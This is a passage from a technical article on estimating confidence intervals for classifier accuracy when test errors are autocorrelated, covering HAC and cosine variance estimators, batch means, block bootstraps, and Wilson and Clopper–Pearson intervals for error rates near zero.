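In the running example, a is 0.8 and the residuals are uncorrelated with a variance of 0.09 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.0324. Dividing by (1 − 0.8)² gives 0.81, which is 9 × 0.09. The expected factor is therefore about 9 for any K, including K = 11, which gave 5.9 without prewhitening.

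How much prewhitening helps depends on how well the first-order pattern fits. A five-point moving average also has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.8, but its true factor is 5. With K = 11, the ordinary Bartlett estimate averages 4.3 and the prewhitened estimate averages 7.7, so the prewhitened interval is 24% too wide. In the video with changing light, a is only 0.0275, so prewhitening changes almost nothing.

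Dividing by (1 − a)² makes the variance estimate unstable when a is close to 1. In *Automatic Order, Bandwidth Selection and Flaws of Eigen Adjustment in HAC Estimation*, Li and Hurvich (2025) simulated 1,000 regressions with 200 observations each and an autocorrelation of 0.95. In one repetition, the multivariate counterpart of a was estimated at 1.0003. That repetition produced an absurd variance estimate, which raised the variance of the estimates across all repetitions to 4.2 × 10¹⁰.

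Andrews and Monahan limit the counterpart of a to 0.97. Li and Hurvich show that this limit can distort regressions whose explanatory variables have a nonzero mean, because it acts on singular values, which depend on that mean, instead of the eigenvalues that matter. They recommend the Burg method, which always gives estimates below 1 in absolute value. The distortion cannot arise for the accuracy of one classifier, because the only coefficient's singular value is its absolute value. The estimate g₁/g₀ is also always below 1, but it can be close to 1, and some software, such as EViews, does not apply the 0.97 limit.

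### Allowing for noise in the variance estimate

Using the critical value 1.96 assumes that the standard error is exact. In the usual theory this holds in the limit, because K/n shrinks to zero as the test gets longer and the noise in V disappears. In a finite test some noise remains, so the interval's width is random, and the interval misses the true accuracy more often than one whose width is fixed at the average.

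Kiefer and Vogelsang developed an alternative in papers from 2002 and 2005. They keep the ratio b = K/n fixed as n grows, so V stays random even in the limit. The ratio of the error in p̂ to its estimated standard error then follows a distribution with heavier tails than the normal, which depends on b and on the weights. For Bartlett weights, their approximate critical value for a 95% interval is

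1.96 + 2.97b + 0.42b² − 0.53b³

These fixed-b critical values also allow for the downward bias from centring. With K = 130 and n = 10,000, b is 0.013 and the critical value is 2.00. The interval in the running example is then 0.9 ± 2.00 × 0.0088, or 0.882 to 0.918. The true variance gives the same interval to three decimals. In a test with 200 examples, the 1.3√n rule gives K = 19 after rounding up, so b is 0.095 and the critical value is 2.25.

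Lazarus and colleagues also recommend an estimator that needs only the ordinary t distribution. It measures how strongly the deviations follow slow cosine waves:

Λⱼ = √(2/n) × Σ dₜ cos( πj(t − ½)/n )

V = (Λ₁² + Λ₂² + … + Λ_ν²)/ν

Slow fluctuations in the errors don't average out over the test, so their strength can be used to estimate the long-run variance. The estimate V is again a sum of squares, with one term for each of ν slow cosine waves, and the critical value comes from the t distribution with ν degrees of freedom. "HAR Inference: Recommendations for Practice" recommends ν = 0.4 × n^(2/3), rounded down, where n is the number of test examples. With 10,000 examples, this gives 185 waves and a critical value of 1.97 for a 95% interval.

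The expected factor in the running example is 8.8, slightly better than with Bartlett weights. In the video with changing light it is only 2.3, compared with 3.4 for the Bartlett estimate with K = 130. The fastest of the 185 waves completes a cycle in about 108 frames, which is too fast for light that changes on average once every 200 frames.

Stata users can apply these recommendations with the harreg package, introduced in the Statalist post *New package on SSC*. The package uses the cosine estimator by default and fixed-b critical values throughout.

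### Stopping rules from simulation

Researchers who use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws random samples that each depend on the previous one, need the same variance to judge how precise their averages are. They usually give full weight to every autocorrelation they include and use the data to choose how many to include.

Charles Geyer's 1992 rule uses a property of reversible chains. In such a chain, the autocovariance at lag h is a weighted sum of powers λʰ, with nonnegative weights and every λ between −1 and 1. Adding the autocovariances at lags 2k and 2k + 1 gives a sum of terms λ²ᵏ(1 + λ) with the same weights, so the true sum cannot be negative. If the estimated sum is negative, the cause must be noise.

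The initial positive sequence estimator adds up the autocorrelations in pairs, at lags (0, 1), (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on, and stops before the first pair whose sum is not positive. If Γ is the total of the included pairs, the inflation factor is 2Γ − 1. The true pair sums also decrease along a convex curve, so Geyer's other two versions, the initial monotone and initial convex sequences, force the estimated sums to do the same, which removes some of the noise.

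The physicist Alan Sokal's rule does not require reversibility. It calculates the factor from the autocorrelations at lags 1 to M, where M is the smallest lag that is at least c/2 times the resulting factor and c is a chosen constant. Sokal considers c = 4 sufficient if the autocorrelations decay exponentially but recommends at least 6 in practice. With c = 6 and the true autocorrelations of the running example, the rule gives M = 27 and a factor of 8.98.

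Sokal's rule assumes that the early lags indicate how long the dependence lasts. In the video with changing light, the first four lags give a factor of only 1.2, and the rule stops there because 4 is more than 3 × 1.2. Geyer's rule does much better because the true pairs stay positive at every lag. With 10,000 frames, noise typically produces a negative pair after roughly 80 lags, when the estimated factor is about 4, which is below 6.5 but higher than any value in the table.

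Reversibility is a reasonable assumption for some test sequences. Every stationary two-state chain is reversible, and so is the video if the light switches to a new random level from time to time. The assumption fails when errors come in cycles. Suppose a rotating blade blocks the camera for two frames in every 20, and the classifier is wrong on those frames and right on all the others. Its accuracy over 10,000 frames is exactly 90% wherever the cycle starts, so the true factor is zero. The autocorrelation is 0.44 at lag 1 and −0.11 at lags 2 through 18. Geyer's rule stops after the first pair and gives a factor of 1.9. The Bartlett estimate with K = 130 gives 0.08, because its long windows contain several full cycles.

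In that case, the only problem with Geyer's interval is that it is too wide. It would be too narrow if negative correlations at short lags hid positive ones at longer lags, which could happen if a camera refocused after each error while the light changed slowly.

### Coverage in simulations

Simulations confirm that too few lags are the main cause of poor coverage. Lazarus and colleagues tested a true hypothesis about the mean of a normally distributed autoregressive series with 200 values and a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.7. The textbook rule with normal critical values rejected it almost 14% of the time instead of 5%, so coverage was about 86%. Bias alone explains this figure, because with so few lags the expected inflation factor is 3.1 instead of 5.7, which implies a coverage of 85%.

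Simulations of the same length gave larger errors for regression coefficients. The table shows how often a nominal 5% test rejected a true hypothesis.

| Method | Autocorrelation 0.3 | Autocorrelation 0.5 | Autocorrelation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett, 0.75 n^(1/3), normal critical values | 8.8% | 11.4% | 18.0% |
| Bartlett, 1.3 √n, fixed-b critical values | 6.7% | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| Cosine waves, t distribution | 6.2% | 7.1% | 9.7% |

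Measured accuracy is a mean, so their results for means are more relevant. In a more realistic test, they generated artificial data from a model of 207 US economic series and tested the mean of each one. For 95% of the series, the false rejection rate was at most 6% with cosine waves, 8% with the longer Bartlett rule and 16% with the textbook rule. The findings also seem to hold when the random shocks are strongly skewed, which matters because correctness indicators are mostly 1 and therefore skewed. However, none of these series consisted of 0s and 1s.

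In *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026) study prediction intervals designed to contain 90% of future values. Each indicator is 1 if the interval contains the value and 0 if it does not, so the indicators resemble the hits and misses of a classifier with 90% accuracy. They estimate the variance from one stretch of n indicators, using Bartlett weights and K = n^(2/3). They then use that estimate with normal critical values to test whether the next n indicators are consistent with 90% coverage. They simulate 10,000 series for each setting.

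In their setting with the weakest dependence, the autocorrelations of the indicators fall roughly as 1/h^1.6. This is much slower than the geometric decay of a Markov chain, but their sum is still finite. The nominal 5% test rejected a true hypothesis in 10.8% of cases with n = 4,096, 8.1% with 16,384, 6.8% with 65,536 and 5.7% with about a million. (With even slower decay, when the sum is infinite, the rejection rate can rise with n instead.)

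At n = 4,096, K is 256, so b is 0.06 and the fixed-b critical value would be about 2.15 instead of 1.96. Using this value would probably remove only some of the excess rejections, because the variance estimate also omits correlations beyond lag 256. In simulations by Shi and colleagues, also with binary outcomes, a Bartlett estimate reduced false rejections from 16.9% to 7.2% when windows overlapped by three quarters.

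## Can blocks of consecutive examples replace autocorrelation estimates?

An evaluator can estimate the variance of measured accuracy by cutting the sequence into long blocks and measuring how much accuracy varies between them, without calculating autocorrelations. The evaluator still has to choose a block length, which plays the same role as the bandwidth of a HAC estimator.

### Batch means

Suppose the n test examples form b blocks of ℓ consecutive examples, with accuracies A₁, …, A_b. The average of these accuracies is p̂. If the blocks are long enough to be nearly independent, their accuracies are an ordinary small sample, and

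s² = [ (A₁ − p̂)² + … + (A_b − p̂)² ]/(b − 1)

SE = s/√b

The 95% interval is p̂ ± t × SE, where t is the critical value of the t distribution with b − 1 degrees of freedom. This method is called batch means.

In the running example, 20 blocks of 500 examples work well. The variance inflation factor for a block of 500 is 8.9, so a block's accuracy has a standard deviation of √(0.09 × 8.9/500) = 0.040. Dividing by √20 gives an expected standard error of about 0.0090. With t = 2.093, the half-width is about 0.019 and the interval runs from 0.881 to 0.919.

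Batch means account for dependence within a block, because it is reflected in s, and miss only the dependence between blocks. The table shows how the choice of blocks affects the results for the running example and for the video with slowly changing light. The coverage figures assume that block accuracies are roughly normal.

| Blocks | Examples per block | t | Typical margin, running example (percentage points) | Coverage, running example | Coverage, changing light |
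|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.960 | ±0.59 | 49% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.962 | ±1.37 | 87% | 61% |
| 200 | 50 | 1.972 | ±1.69 | 94% | 74% |
| 100 | 100 | 1.984 | ±1.75 | 94% | 82% |
| 20 | 500 | 2.093 | ±1.87 | 95% | 93% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 2.776 | ±2.50 | 95% | 95% |

Short blocks miss some of the dependence because a burst of errors often continues into the next block. With blocks of 10, the accuracies of neighbouring blocks in the running example have a correlation of 0.29, but the formula for s assumes zero correlation.

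Very long blocks give the right coverage, but there are few of them, so the interval's width varies widely from test to test. With 5 blocks, the margin in the running example would fall between ±0.9 and ±4.2 points in 95% of tests, compared with ±1.3 to ±2.5 for 20 blocks. With two blocks, the t critical value is 12.7 and the typical margin is ±11 points.

On the video, using 20 blocks works better than any of the bandwidth rules, the best of which had 85% coverage, because a block of 500 frames is longer than the bandwidths those rules produce.

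Blocks can also reveal dependence that is hard to see in single frames. Neighbouring frames of the video have a correlation of only 0.0275, but the accuracies of neighbouring 50-frame blocks have a correlation of 0.40, because averaging removes much of the random variation between frames and keeps the effect of the light. With 200 blocks, the standard error of that correlation is about 0.07, so an evaluator would notice it and try longer blocks. The check becomes less precise as the blocks get longer and fewer, and with 20 blocks the standard error is about 0.22.

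### Overlapping blocks

An evaluator can use every run of ℓ consecutive examples, of which there are n − ℓ + 1, instead of 20 separate blocks. The long-run variance estimate is ℓ times the average of (A − p̂)² over all runs. It is nearly the same as the Bartlett estimate with K + 1 = ℓ.

The Bartlett estimator averages these same squares, since ℓ(A − p̂)² is the squared sum of the deviations in a run, divided by ℓ. But it also includes incomplete windows at the two ends of the sequence. With n = 10,000 and ℓ = 131, both estimators use the same 9,870 complete windows, and the Bartlett estimator adds 260 incomplete ones.

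When blocks are long, using overlapping blocks instead of non-overlapping blocks of the same length lowers the variance of the long-run variance estimate by about a third. With blocks of 500 examples in a test set of 10,000, the relative noise in that estimate falls from about 32% to 26%, not counting the extra noise from long bursts.

### Resampling blocks

The bootstrap estimates a standard error by resampling the test data. In its original form, it draws n single examples at random with replacement, computes accuracy on them, and repeats this many times. The spread of the resulting accuracies estimates the standard error.

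Drawing single examples destroys the bursts. Take the ten frames

1 1 1 1 0 0 1 1 1 1

and suppose the random draws are frames 3, 6, 9, 1, 5, 10, 2, 7, 5 and 8. The resample is

1 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 1

The errors are now isolated. In any such resample, an error is as likely after an error as after a correct answer, and the standard error over all possible resamples is √(0.16/10) = 0.126, the same as the binomial value.

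Now draw five blocks of two frames instead, starting at frames 7, 5, 2, 9 and 4:

1 1 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 0

The burst has survived, and over all possible resamples the standard error rises to 0.153.

This is the moving-block bootstrap, which Künsch (1989) and Liu and Singh (1992) developed independently, according to *CovEsts* (2026), a paper on autocovariance estimation. It has four steps:

1. Choose a block length ℓ and list all n − ℓ + 1 blocks of consecutive examples.
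2. Draw blocks at random with replacement, join them end to end, and stop at n examples, cutting the last block if necessary.
3. Compute accuracy on the resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times. Use the standard deviation of the results as the standard error, or their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the interval.

Examples near the ends of the sequence belong to fewer blocks than the others and so get too little weight. Of the ten frames, the first and last belong to one block each and the rest to two, so the average accuracy over all resamples is 0.778 instead of 0.8. The circular block bootstrap (Politis and Romano, 1992) fixes this by letting blocks wrap around from the last example to the first. This gives n blocks, the average returns to 0.8, and the standard error for the ten frames is 0.148.

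In a resample made from fixed-length blocks, some neighbours always come from the same block and others always straddle a join, so the correlation between neighbours depends on their position. The stationary bootstrap (Politis and Romano, 1994) removes this pattern by making the block lengths random:

1. Start at a randomly chosen example.
2. For each following place, jump to a new random example with probability q. Otherwise take the next example in the original sequence, continuing from the last to the first.
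3. Stop at n examples, compute accuracy, and repeat.

The block lengths then follow a geometric distribution with mean 1/q. *Generalised block bootstrap and its use in meteorology* (2016) notes that only this distribution makes the resampled sequence stationary.

The stationary bootstrap, which uses blocks of random length, estimates variance less precisely than overlapping blocks of fixed length. *A note on the stationary bootstrap's variance* (2009) shows that, in long sequences, the bootstrap's variance estimate is exactly as noisy as one from non-overlapping blocks of the same average length. *Limit Theory under Network Dependence and Nonstationarity* (2023) calls the stationary bootstrap unattractive because its errors are larger than those of fixed-length blocks, whether or not the blocks overlap, but this overstates its disadvantage against non-overlapping blocks.

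Resampling is unnecessary for plain accuracy. The resampled accuracy is an average of independently drawn blocks, so its variance is the variance of the block accuracies divided by the number drawn. Apart from end effects, this is again the overlapping batch means estimate. More resamples also don't make up for having few blocks. With 2,000 resamples, the simulation adds an error of about 1.6% to the standard error, but with overlapping blocks of 500 examples in a test of 10,000, the error from the data is at least 13%.

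### Choosing the block length

Block length involves the same trade-off between bias and noise as the bandwidth, so the length with the smallest mean squared error also grows as n^(1/3). Politis and White (2004) turned this into an automatic rule, and Patton, Politis and White corrected it in 2009. In terms of s, the measure of how slowly the autocorrelations fade, the corrected lengths are

ℓ = (1.5 × s² × n)^(1/3) for the circular bootstrap

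1/q = (s² × n)^(1/3) for the stationary bootstrap

The block-length formula for the circular block bootstrap is the same as Andrews's formula for the Bartlett bandwidth, so it again gives 67 in the running example. For the stationary bootstrap, the average block length is 58, whereas the 2004 formula would have given 45.

The rule estimates s from lags up to twice the lag after which five estimated autocorrelations in a row are smaller than 2√(log₁₀n / n). For n = 10,000 this threshold is 0.04. The autocorrelations in the video with changing light are never above 0.0275, so the search usually ends within the first few lags. The blocks will then be at most a few dozen frames long, but they need to be about 500 frames long.

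Many researchers make the block length proportional to the cube root of the number of observations, n, and guess the constant. *The Hiremath Early Detection (HED) Score* (2026) uses blocks of length n^(1/3). *Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series* (2026) uses 4 times the cube root of an effective number of observations. If n and the effective number are both 10,000, the block lengths are 21 and 86.

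The right constant depends on the data. It is 3.1 in the running example, where blocks of 21 examples would lower coverage to about 92%. A constant of 1 suits first-order autocorrelation of about 0.36. The detector scores in the HED paper are autocorrelated because the detector smooths them over time, so they probably need longer blocks than the paper uses.

The best rate also depends on the purpose. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) points out that the length with the smallest mean squared error varies with the quantity being estimated. For a test of stationarity, *Simultaneous multiple change-point and factor analysis for high-dimensional time series* (2016) cites a proposal to replace the cube root with n^(1/5). A confidence interval for accuracy calls for longer blocks than the cube-root rule gives, for the same reason as with bandwidths: bias harms coverage more than noise does.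 (Under long memory, even long blocks can fail.)

### Metrics that are not averages

Resampling is worth the trouble for metrics that are not averages over examples. A common one is F1, which for a single class is

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of examples that the classifier correctly assigns to the class, FP the number it wrongly assigns to it, and FN the number it misses. Macro-F1 is the average of F1 over all classes. F1 is not an average of per-example correctness indicators, so the formulas for accuracy do not apply directly. A block bootstrap needs only one change, which is that each example keeps its prediction and true label so that step 3 can recompute F1 from the whole resample. *AGB Atmospheres in Binary Environments* (2026), a study of simulated stars, likewise uses a formula for means and a block bootstrap for ratios and asymmetries. Its blocks are five correlation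 times long unless that would leave fewer than ten blocks.

The choice of metric can matter more than the interval. Shi and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between two classifiers on the HARTH recordings, but one led by 13.2 points in macro-F1, with an interval of 10.4 to 16.0. More than half of that lead came from two classes, walking up stairs and walking down stairs, which together make up less than 2% of the windows. Rare classes complicate resampling because some resamples may contain none of their examples, which can leave F1 as 0/0. Shi and colleagues keep the list of classes fixed and count F1 as zero in that case.

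Even F1 does not strictly require resampling. Let xₜ be 2 for a true positive and 0 otherwise, and let yₜ be 2 for a true positive, 1 for a false positive or a miss, and 0 otherwise. F1 is then the ratio of the two averages, x̄/ȳ, and in a long test its error is close to the average of

uₜ = (xₜ − F1 × yₜ)/ȳ

An evaluator can use uₜ in place of the deviations of the correctness indicators in a Bartlett or batch means calculation. Shi and colleagues used this influence-function approach for macro-F1 on a second dataset, WISDM, and got an interval nearly identical to that from a block bootstrap with 1,999 resamples. The bootstrap's advantage is that the evaluator does not have to derive uₜ for each new metric.

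For some statistics the block bootstrap gives wrong answers. Bhandari (2026), in *Measuring the Arrow of Time*, estimates a quantity from two separate parts of a time series so that their errors do not multiply. A bootstrap resample can put copies of the same observation in both parts, which brings the bias back. Some of the resulting intervals did not even contain their own estimate. Bhandari instead uses a block jackknife, which leaves out one block at a time, recomputes the statistic and combines the K results as

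SE² = (K − 1)/K × [ sum of squared differences from their average ]

No observation appears twice. For accuracy with equal blocks, this formula gives exactly the batch means standard error.

### Block choices in recent evaluations

Bootstrap intervals are often too narrow when there are few blocks, because taking percentiles does not widen the interval to account for noise in the estimated variance, as using the t distribution does. Even when block accuracies are independent and normally distributed, a 95% percentile interval from non-overlapping blocks covers the true accuracy roughly 93% of the time with 20 blocks, 90% with 10 and 85% with 5.

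Bhandari's simulations are weaker evidence for this problem than they seem. The jackknife intervals had 93.7% coverage instead of 95%, which Bhandari attributes to the small number of blocks. But with 300 simulated datasets, the standard error of that figure is about 1.4 points, so the shortfall could be chance.

Machine-learning researchers vary widely in how well they justify their block lengths. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Atmospheric Super-Resolution from Heterogeneous In Situ Observations through Composable Interfaces*, reconstructed the weather over the United States twice a day throughout 2020. Adding aircraft and surface-station data to weather-balloon data lowered the error by 9.24%, with an interval of 8.92% to 9.57%. For the interval, they used circular blocks of 14 days (28 of the year's 732 time slots) and left missing times as gaps so that blocks kept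 their true length. They reason that successive times can belong to the same weather system, which supports blocks of at least several days but not 14 days in particular.

The exact block length hardly matters for the main result, because the interval would have to be about 28 times as wide to include zero. It matters more for the global result, an error reduction of 0.035% with an interval of 0.008% to 0.062%. That interval would include zero if it were about a third wider.

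Forecast intervals are a closer parallel to classifier accuracy because each interval either contains the true value or misses it. In *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) bootstrapped four test sets of 208 to 876 points using moving blocks of 20 points. Twenty points cover 20 months in one series, 20 weeks in another and 20 days in the other two, so a single block length is unlikely to suit them all. They acknowledge that their bootstrap intervals are too narrow if dependence lasts longer than 20 points.

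The block intervals nevertheless reflected both positive and negative dependence. For weekly gasoline prices, prediction intervals from a method with a fixed error level contained 56.2% of outcomes, and the block interval of 47.9% to 65.3% is 1.7 times as wide as the binomial one. For monthly utility output, prediction intervals from a method that raises its target coverage after every miss contained 88.5%, and the block interval of 85.1% to 91.8% is 23% narrower than the binomial one. Negative autocorrelation would have this effect, and raising the target after a miss plausibly makes a second miss less likely. But the 208 monthly points contain only about ten blocks, so part of the narrowing is probably an artefact.

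Dahal, Abdelfattah and Rahimi (2026), in *Does Anchor Selection Matter in 4D Gaussian Streaming?*, based their block lengths on the data. They compared ways of reconstructing moving scenes, using the image quality of 299 video frames per scene. They chose blocks of 15 frames for the scene with an integrated autocorrelation time of about 6 frames, and blocks of 50 for the scene where it was about 47. In the first scene, the interval's width barely changed for block lengths from 10 to 50, which is good support for using 15.

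The second scene is harder to judge. They describe 50 frames as safely above the correlation length, but if the autocorrelations fall geometrically, blocks of 50 give an inflation factor of about 27, while the true factor for 299 frames is about 43. There are also only six blocks, so by the fixed-b formula for Bartlett weights, a 95% interval would need a critical value of about 2.46 instead of 1.96.

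However, these calculations use the autocorrelation of image quality itself, while the intervals are for the difference in quality between two methods on the same frames. Taking the difference removes much of the effect of frame difficulty that the two methods share, so the differences may be much less correlated and blocks of 50 may be long enough. The autocorrelation time of the differences would have been a better guide to the block length.

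## How should the interval be built when accuracy is close to 100%?

When accuracy is close to 100%, an interval can be wrong even if its standard error is right, because an error rate based on only a few errors is not normally distributed. Autocorrelation makes this worse by reducing the effective number of errors. The formulas are simplest for errors, so p again stands for the error rate and p̂ for its observed value. Subtracting both limits from 1 gives the interval for accuracy.

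### Why the symmetric interval fails

If the true error rate is 2% and the test has 150 independent examples, the classifier makes three errors on average. The error count cannot go below zero but sometimes reaches seven or eight, so its distribution is skewed.

The Wald interval works poorly here because its width depends on the observed error rate. When a test has one error, the estimate is too low and the standard error is too small, 0.0066 instead of 0.0114, so the interval ends at 0.0197, just below the true value of 2%. The whole interval lies below 2% in the 19.6% of tests with no errors or one error, and above 2% in only 0.3% of tests. The nominal 95% interval therefore covers the true value only 80% of the time, and nearly all its misses make the classifier look too good.

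More data can lower the coverage. For a true error rate of 0.5%, Brown and colleagues found that coverage rises to 94.5% at 591 independent examples, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop comes from tests with exactly one error, which are about 15% of the total and have an upper limit of about (1 + 1.96)/n. At n = 592 this limit falls below 0.005, so the intervals from these tests no longer contain the true error rate.

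The Wald interval can also contain impossible values. Kott, Andersson and Nerman (2001), in *Two-Sided Coverage Intervals for Small Proportions Based on Survey Data*, point out that its lower limit for a small proportion can be negative. When that proportion is a classifier's error rate, a negative lower limit means an upper limit on accuracy above 100%. Cutting the interval off at 100% removes the impossible values but does not change its coverage, because the true accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

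When accuracy is close to 100%, intervals that miss the true value do so because their lower limit is too high, so the problem is worst for evaluators who report only that limit. *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) notes that skewness can make one-sided limits harder to get right than two-sided ones.

### Effective examples and effective errors

The Wilson interval uses the standard error that each candidate error rate would imply, instead of the one implied by the observed rate. It contains every p for which

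|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √( p(1 − p)/n )

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With x errors in n examples, solving for p gives the limits

( x + z²/2 ± z × √( x(n − x)/n + z²/4 ) ) / (n + z²)

*A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* explains why the Wilson method works better than the Wald method. The Wald method divides the error in p̂ by an estimated standard error, which varies a great deal from sample to sample when p is small. For independent examples, the Wilson method divides by a quantity that does not vary. The note extends the Wilson method to correlated samples by replacing n with the effective sample size, and the error count x with the effective error count, which is p̂ times the effective sample size.

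The Clopper–Pearson interval comes directly from binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the error rate at which the probability of x or fewer errors is 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which the probability of x or more errors is 2.5%. For independent examples, its coverage is at least 95% and usually higher. Effective error counts are rarely whole numbers, so software computes the limits from the beta distribution, as the 2.5% quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1) and the 97.5% quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x).

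For example, a test of 600 windows with 12 errors has an observed error rate of 2%. If the variance inflation factor is 4, the effective sample size is 600/4 = 150 and the effective error count is 12/4 = 3. The table gives the 95% intervals for the error rate.

| Interval | 600 examples, 12 errors (ignoring dependence) | 150 effective examples, 3 effective errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.009 to 0.031 | −0.002 to 0.042 |
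| Wilson | 0.011 to 0.035 | 0.007 to 0.057 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.010 to 0.035 | 0.004 to 0.057 |

In terms of accuracy, the corrected Wilson interval runs from 94.3% to 99.3%. The corrected Wald interval runs from 95.8% to 100.2%.

Effective counts give the right variance but not necessarily the right skewness. If every burst had exactly four errors, the 12 errors would form three bursts, and the effective error count would equal the number of bursts. Burst lengths usually vary, which makes the error count more skewed than a binomial count with the same effective size.

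Suppose bursts start at random and have geometrically distributed lengths averaging 2.5 errors, as in a two-state Markov chain with rare errors. The inflation factor is again about 4. If the true error rate is 2%, there are 600 windows and the inflation factor is known, coverage is about 96% for the Wilson interval, 98% for Clopper–Pearson and 87% for Wald. The Wilson interval therefore works well with bursts, provided the inflation factor is right.

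### Allowing for an estimated inflation factor

In practice the evaluator estimates the inflation factor from the same data. In surveys, where people in the same household or district tend to give similar answers, statisticians have the same problem. Korn and Graubard proposed a correction in 1998, in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*. They multiply the effective sample size by

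( t₍ₙ₋₁₎ / t₍d₎ )²

and put the result into the Clopper–Pearson formula. Here t₍d₎ is the critical value of the t distribution with d degrees of freedom, and d is the number of sampled clusters minus the number of strata (groups sampled separately). Dean and Pagano later replaced the numerator with z. In a Wald interval, their version has the same effect as using t₍d₎ instead of 1.96, because the width is proportional to 1 divided by the square root of the sample size. Changing the sample size instead of the critical value makes the correction usable with the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson formulas as well.

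For a single test sequence, blocks can replace clusters. If the factor of 4 came from 20 blocks of 30 windows, then d = 19 and t₍d₎ = 2.093. Both versions of the correction reduce the 150 effective examples to about 132, and the Wilson interval becomes 0.006 to 0.061. With only five blocks, there would be 75 effective examples and the interval would be 0.005 to 0.082. For a Bartlett estimate, the fixed-b critical value can replace t₍d₎. With 600 windows and K = 32, this value is 2.12, which gives 128 effective examples.

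### Evidence from clustered data

Franco, Little and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*, tested these intervals in 648 simulated settings with 10,000 samples each. The samples had 30 to 280 members in clusters of one to seven, the proportions were 5%, 10% and 30%, and the correlation within clusters ranged from 0.001 to 0.25. The Wald interval performed very poorly even with the true effective sample size. The Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and similar intervals rarely had coverage much below 95% with the true size, but often fell short when it was estimated. They conclude that noise in this estimate is the main cause of poor coverage.

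They also compared two remedies, Dean and Pagano's correction and a less noisy variance estimate that assumes the same correlation within all clusters. Both widened the intervals by about 7% on average, but the second gave slightly better coverage despite some bias from that assumption. Coverage was worst for clusters of seven with a correlation of 0.25, where even the Clopper–Pearson interval fell below 95%, by at most 1.5 percentage points. They recommend Clopper–Pearson only when avoiding low coverage is the overriding concern, because it is much wider than the Wilson interval.

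For a test sequence, the equivalent of their preferred estimate would be an inflation factor from a fitted Markov chain instead of a HAC estimate. But the bias could be much larger, as it was with the one-lag formula for the video with slowly changing light.

*A Comparison of Some Approximate Confidence Intervals for a Single Proportion* (Saha, Miller and Wang, 2015) compared 15 intervals in 180 settings, with 10,000 simulated datasets for each setting. The settings had 19 to 100 clusters, proportions from 5% to 50%, and correlations within clusters of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. Median coverage was 95.0% and 95.1% for two versions of the Wilson interval, 94.3% and 94.2% for two Wald versions, and 96.5% for Clopper–Pearson with the Korn–Graubard correction.

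The medians include many settings in which errors are common, so they are little help in judging intervals for accuracies near 100%. With 19 clusters and a proportion of 5%, or between 1.5 and 4 effective errors, the first Wilson version had coverage of 95.4% to 96.1%. Saha and colleagues report coverage of up to 97.8% for the Wald interval in the same settings. This is surprisingly high, since the ordinary Wald interval has coverage of only about 90% with the equivalent 79 independent examples. Their results support the Wilson interval but are weak evidence that the Wald interval is safe.

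Anglin studied classifiers tested on multiple texts from each person, using a simulated population of 2,000 people with 60 texts each. The classifier's accuracy varied from person to person, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 10 points, so the correlation between results for the same person was about 0.1. Anglin drew 1,000 samples for each number of people from 5 to 50, with an average of 3 or 30 texts per person.

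The Agresti–Coull interval is a close relative of the Wilson interval that adds roughly two correct answers and two errors to the data before applying the Wald formula. With about 30 texts per person and no correction for clustering, its coverage was only about 65%. With 20 people, using the effective sample size raised coverage to 93.0%, and adding Dean and Pagano's correction raised it to 94.7%. Anglin concludes that both corrections are necessary. The second matters less than the first, and it matters most when there are few people.

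Anglin also found that the percentile bootstrap is no better than the Wald interval at high accuracies. With 20 independent examples and a true rate of 95%, both intervals contained the true rate 66% of the time. Adding one artificial success and one artificial failure before resampling largely solved the problem. For clustered data, Anglin adds an artificial person with one success and one failure. A block bootstrap could include an artificial block in the same way, but Anglin did not simulate that case.

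All three studies concern clusters, so applying their results to a time series is an extension. In their simulations, any two members of a cluster have the same correlation, different clusters are independent, and the analyst knows where each cluster begins and ends. In a test sequence, correlation fades gradually, and the evaluator chooses the blocks. (When there are many recordings or people, these can serve as clusters directly.)

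Crow and Miles's simulations of two-state Markov chains support asymmetric limits more directly, although they did not use the Wilson formula. Their estimates of the dependence were too low when there were few errors.

The 600-window test has this problem too. Its 12 errors would form about five bursts, so at least two thirds of the 20 blocks would probably contain no errors, and the block accuracies would be far from the normal distribution that the t correction assumes. In a Markov chain with these burst lengths, the probability of an error after an error is 0.6. Estimating this probability from 12 errors gives a standard error of 0.14 and a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.88. The ends of that interval correspond to inflation factors of 1.9 and 15, which give upper Wilson limits for the error rate of 4% and 12%. The uncertainty about the inflation factor matters more than the choice between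 Wilson and Clopper–Pearson.

### No errors at all

If the classifier is right on all 600 windows, every deviation from the average is zero. The estimated autocorrelation is then 0/0 at every lag, so it is undefined, and so is the effective sample size. Every bootstrap resample has an accuracy of 100%. The survey methods do not help, because the note on Wilson intervals requires a positive variance estimate, and Franco and colleagues exclude all samples without one. Some survey software uses the raw sample size in this case, which amounts to assuming independence.

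When a classifier makes no errors on n independent examples, the usual solution is the rule of three, which gives about 3/n as a one-sided 95% upper limit for the error rate. If the error rate is p, the probability of no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. For n = 600, the limit is 0.5%.

When errors come in bursts, an error-free test shows only that no burst occurred. Let L be the average number of errors in a burst. A long test contains np/L bursts on average, so if they start at random, the probability of no errors is approximately

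exp( −np/L )

This falls to 5% when p is about 3L/n. The rule of three still holds for bursts, but each burst contributes L errors.

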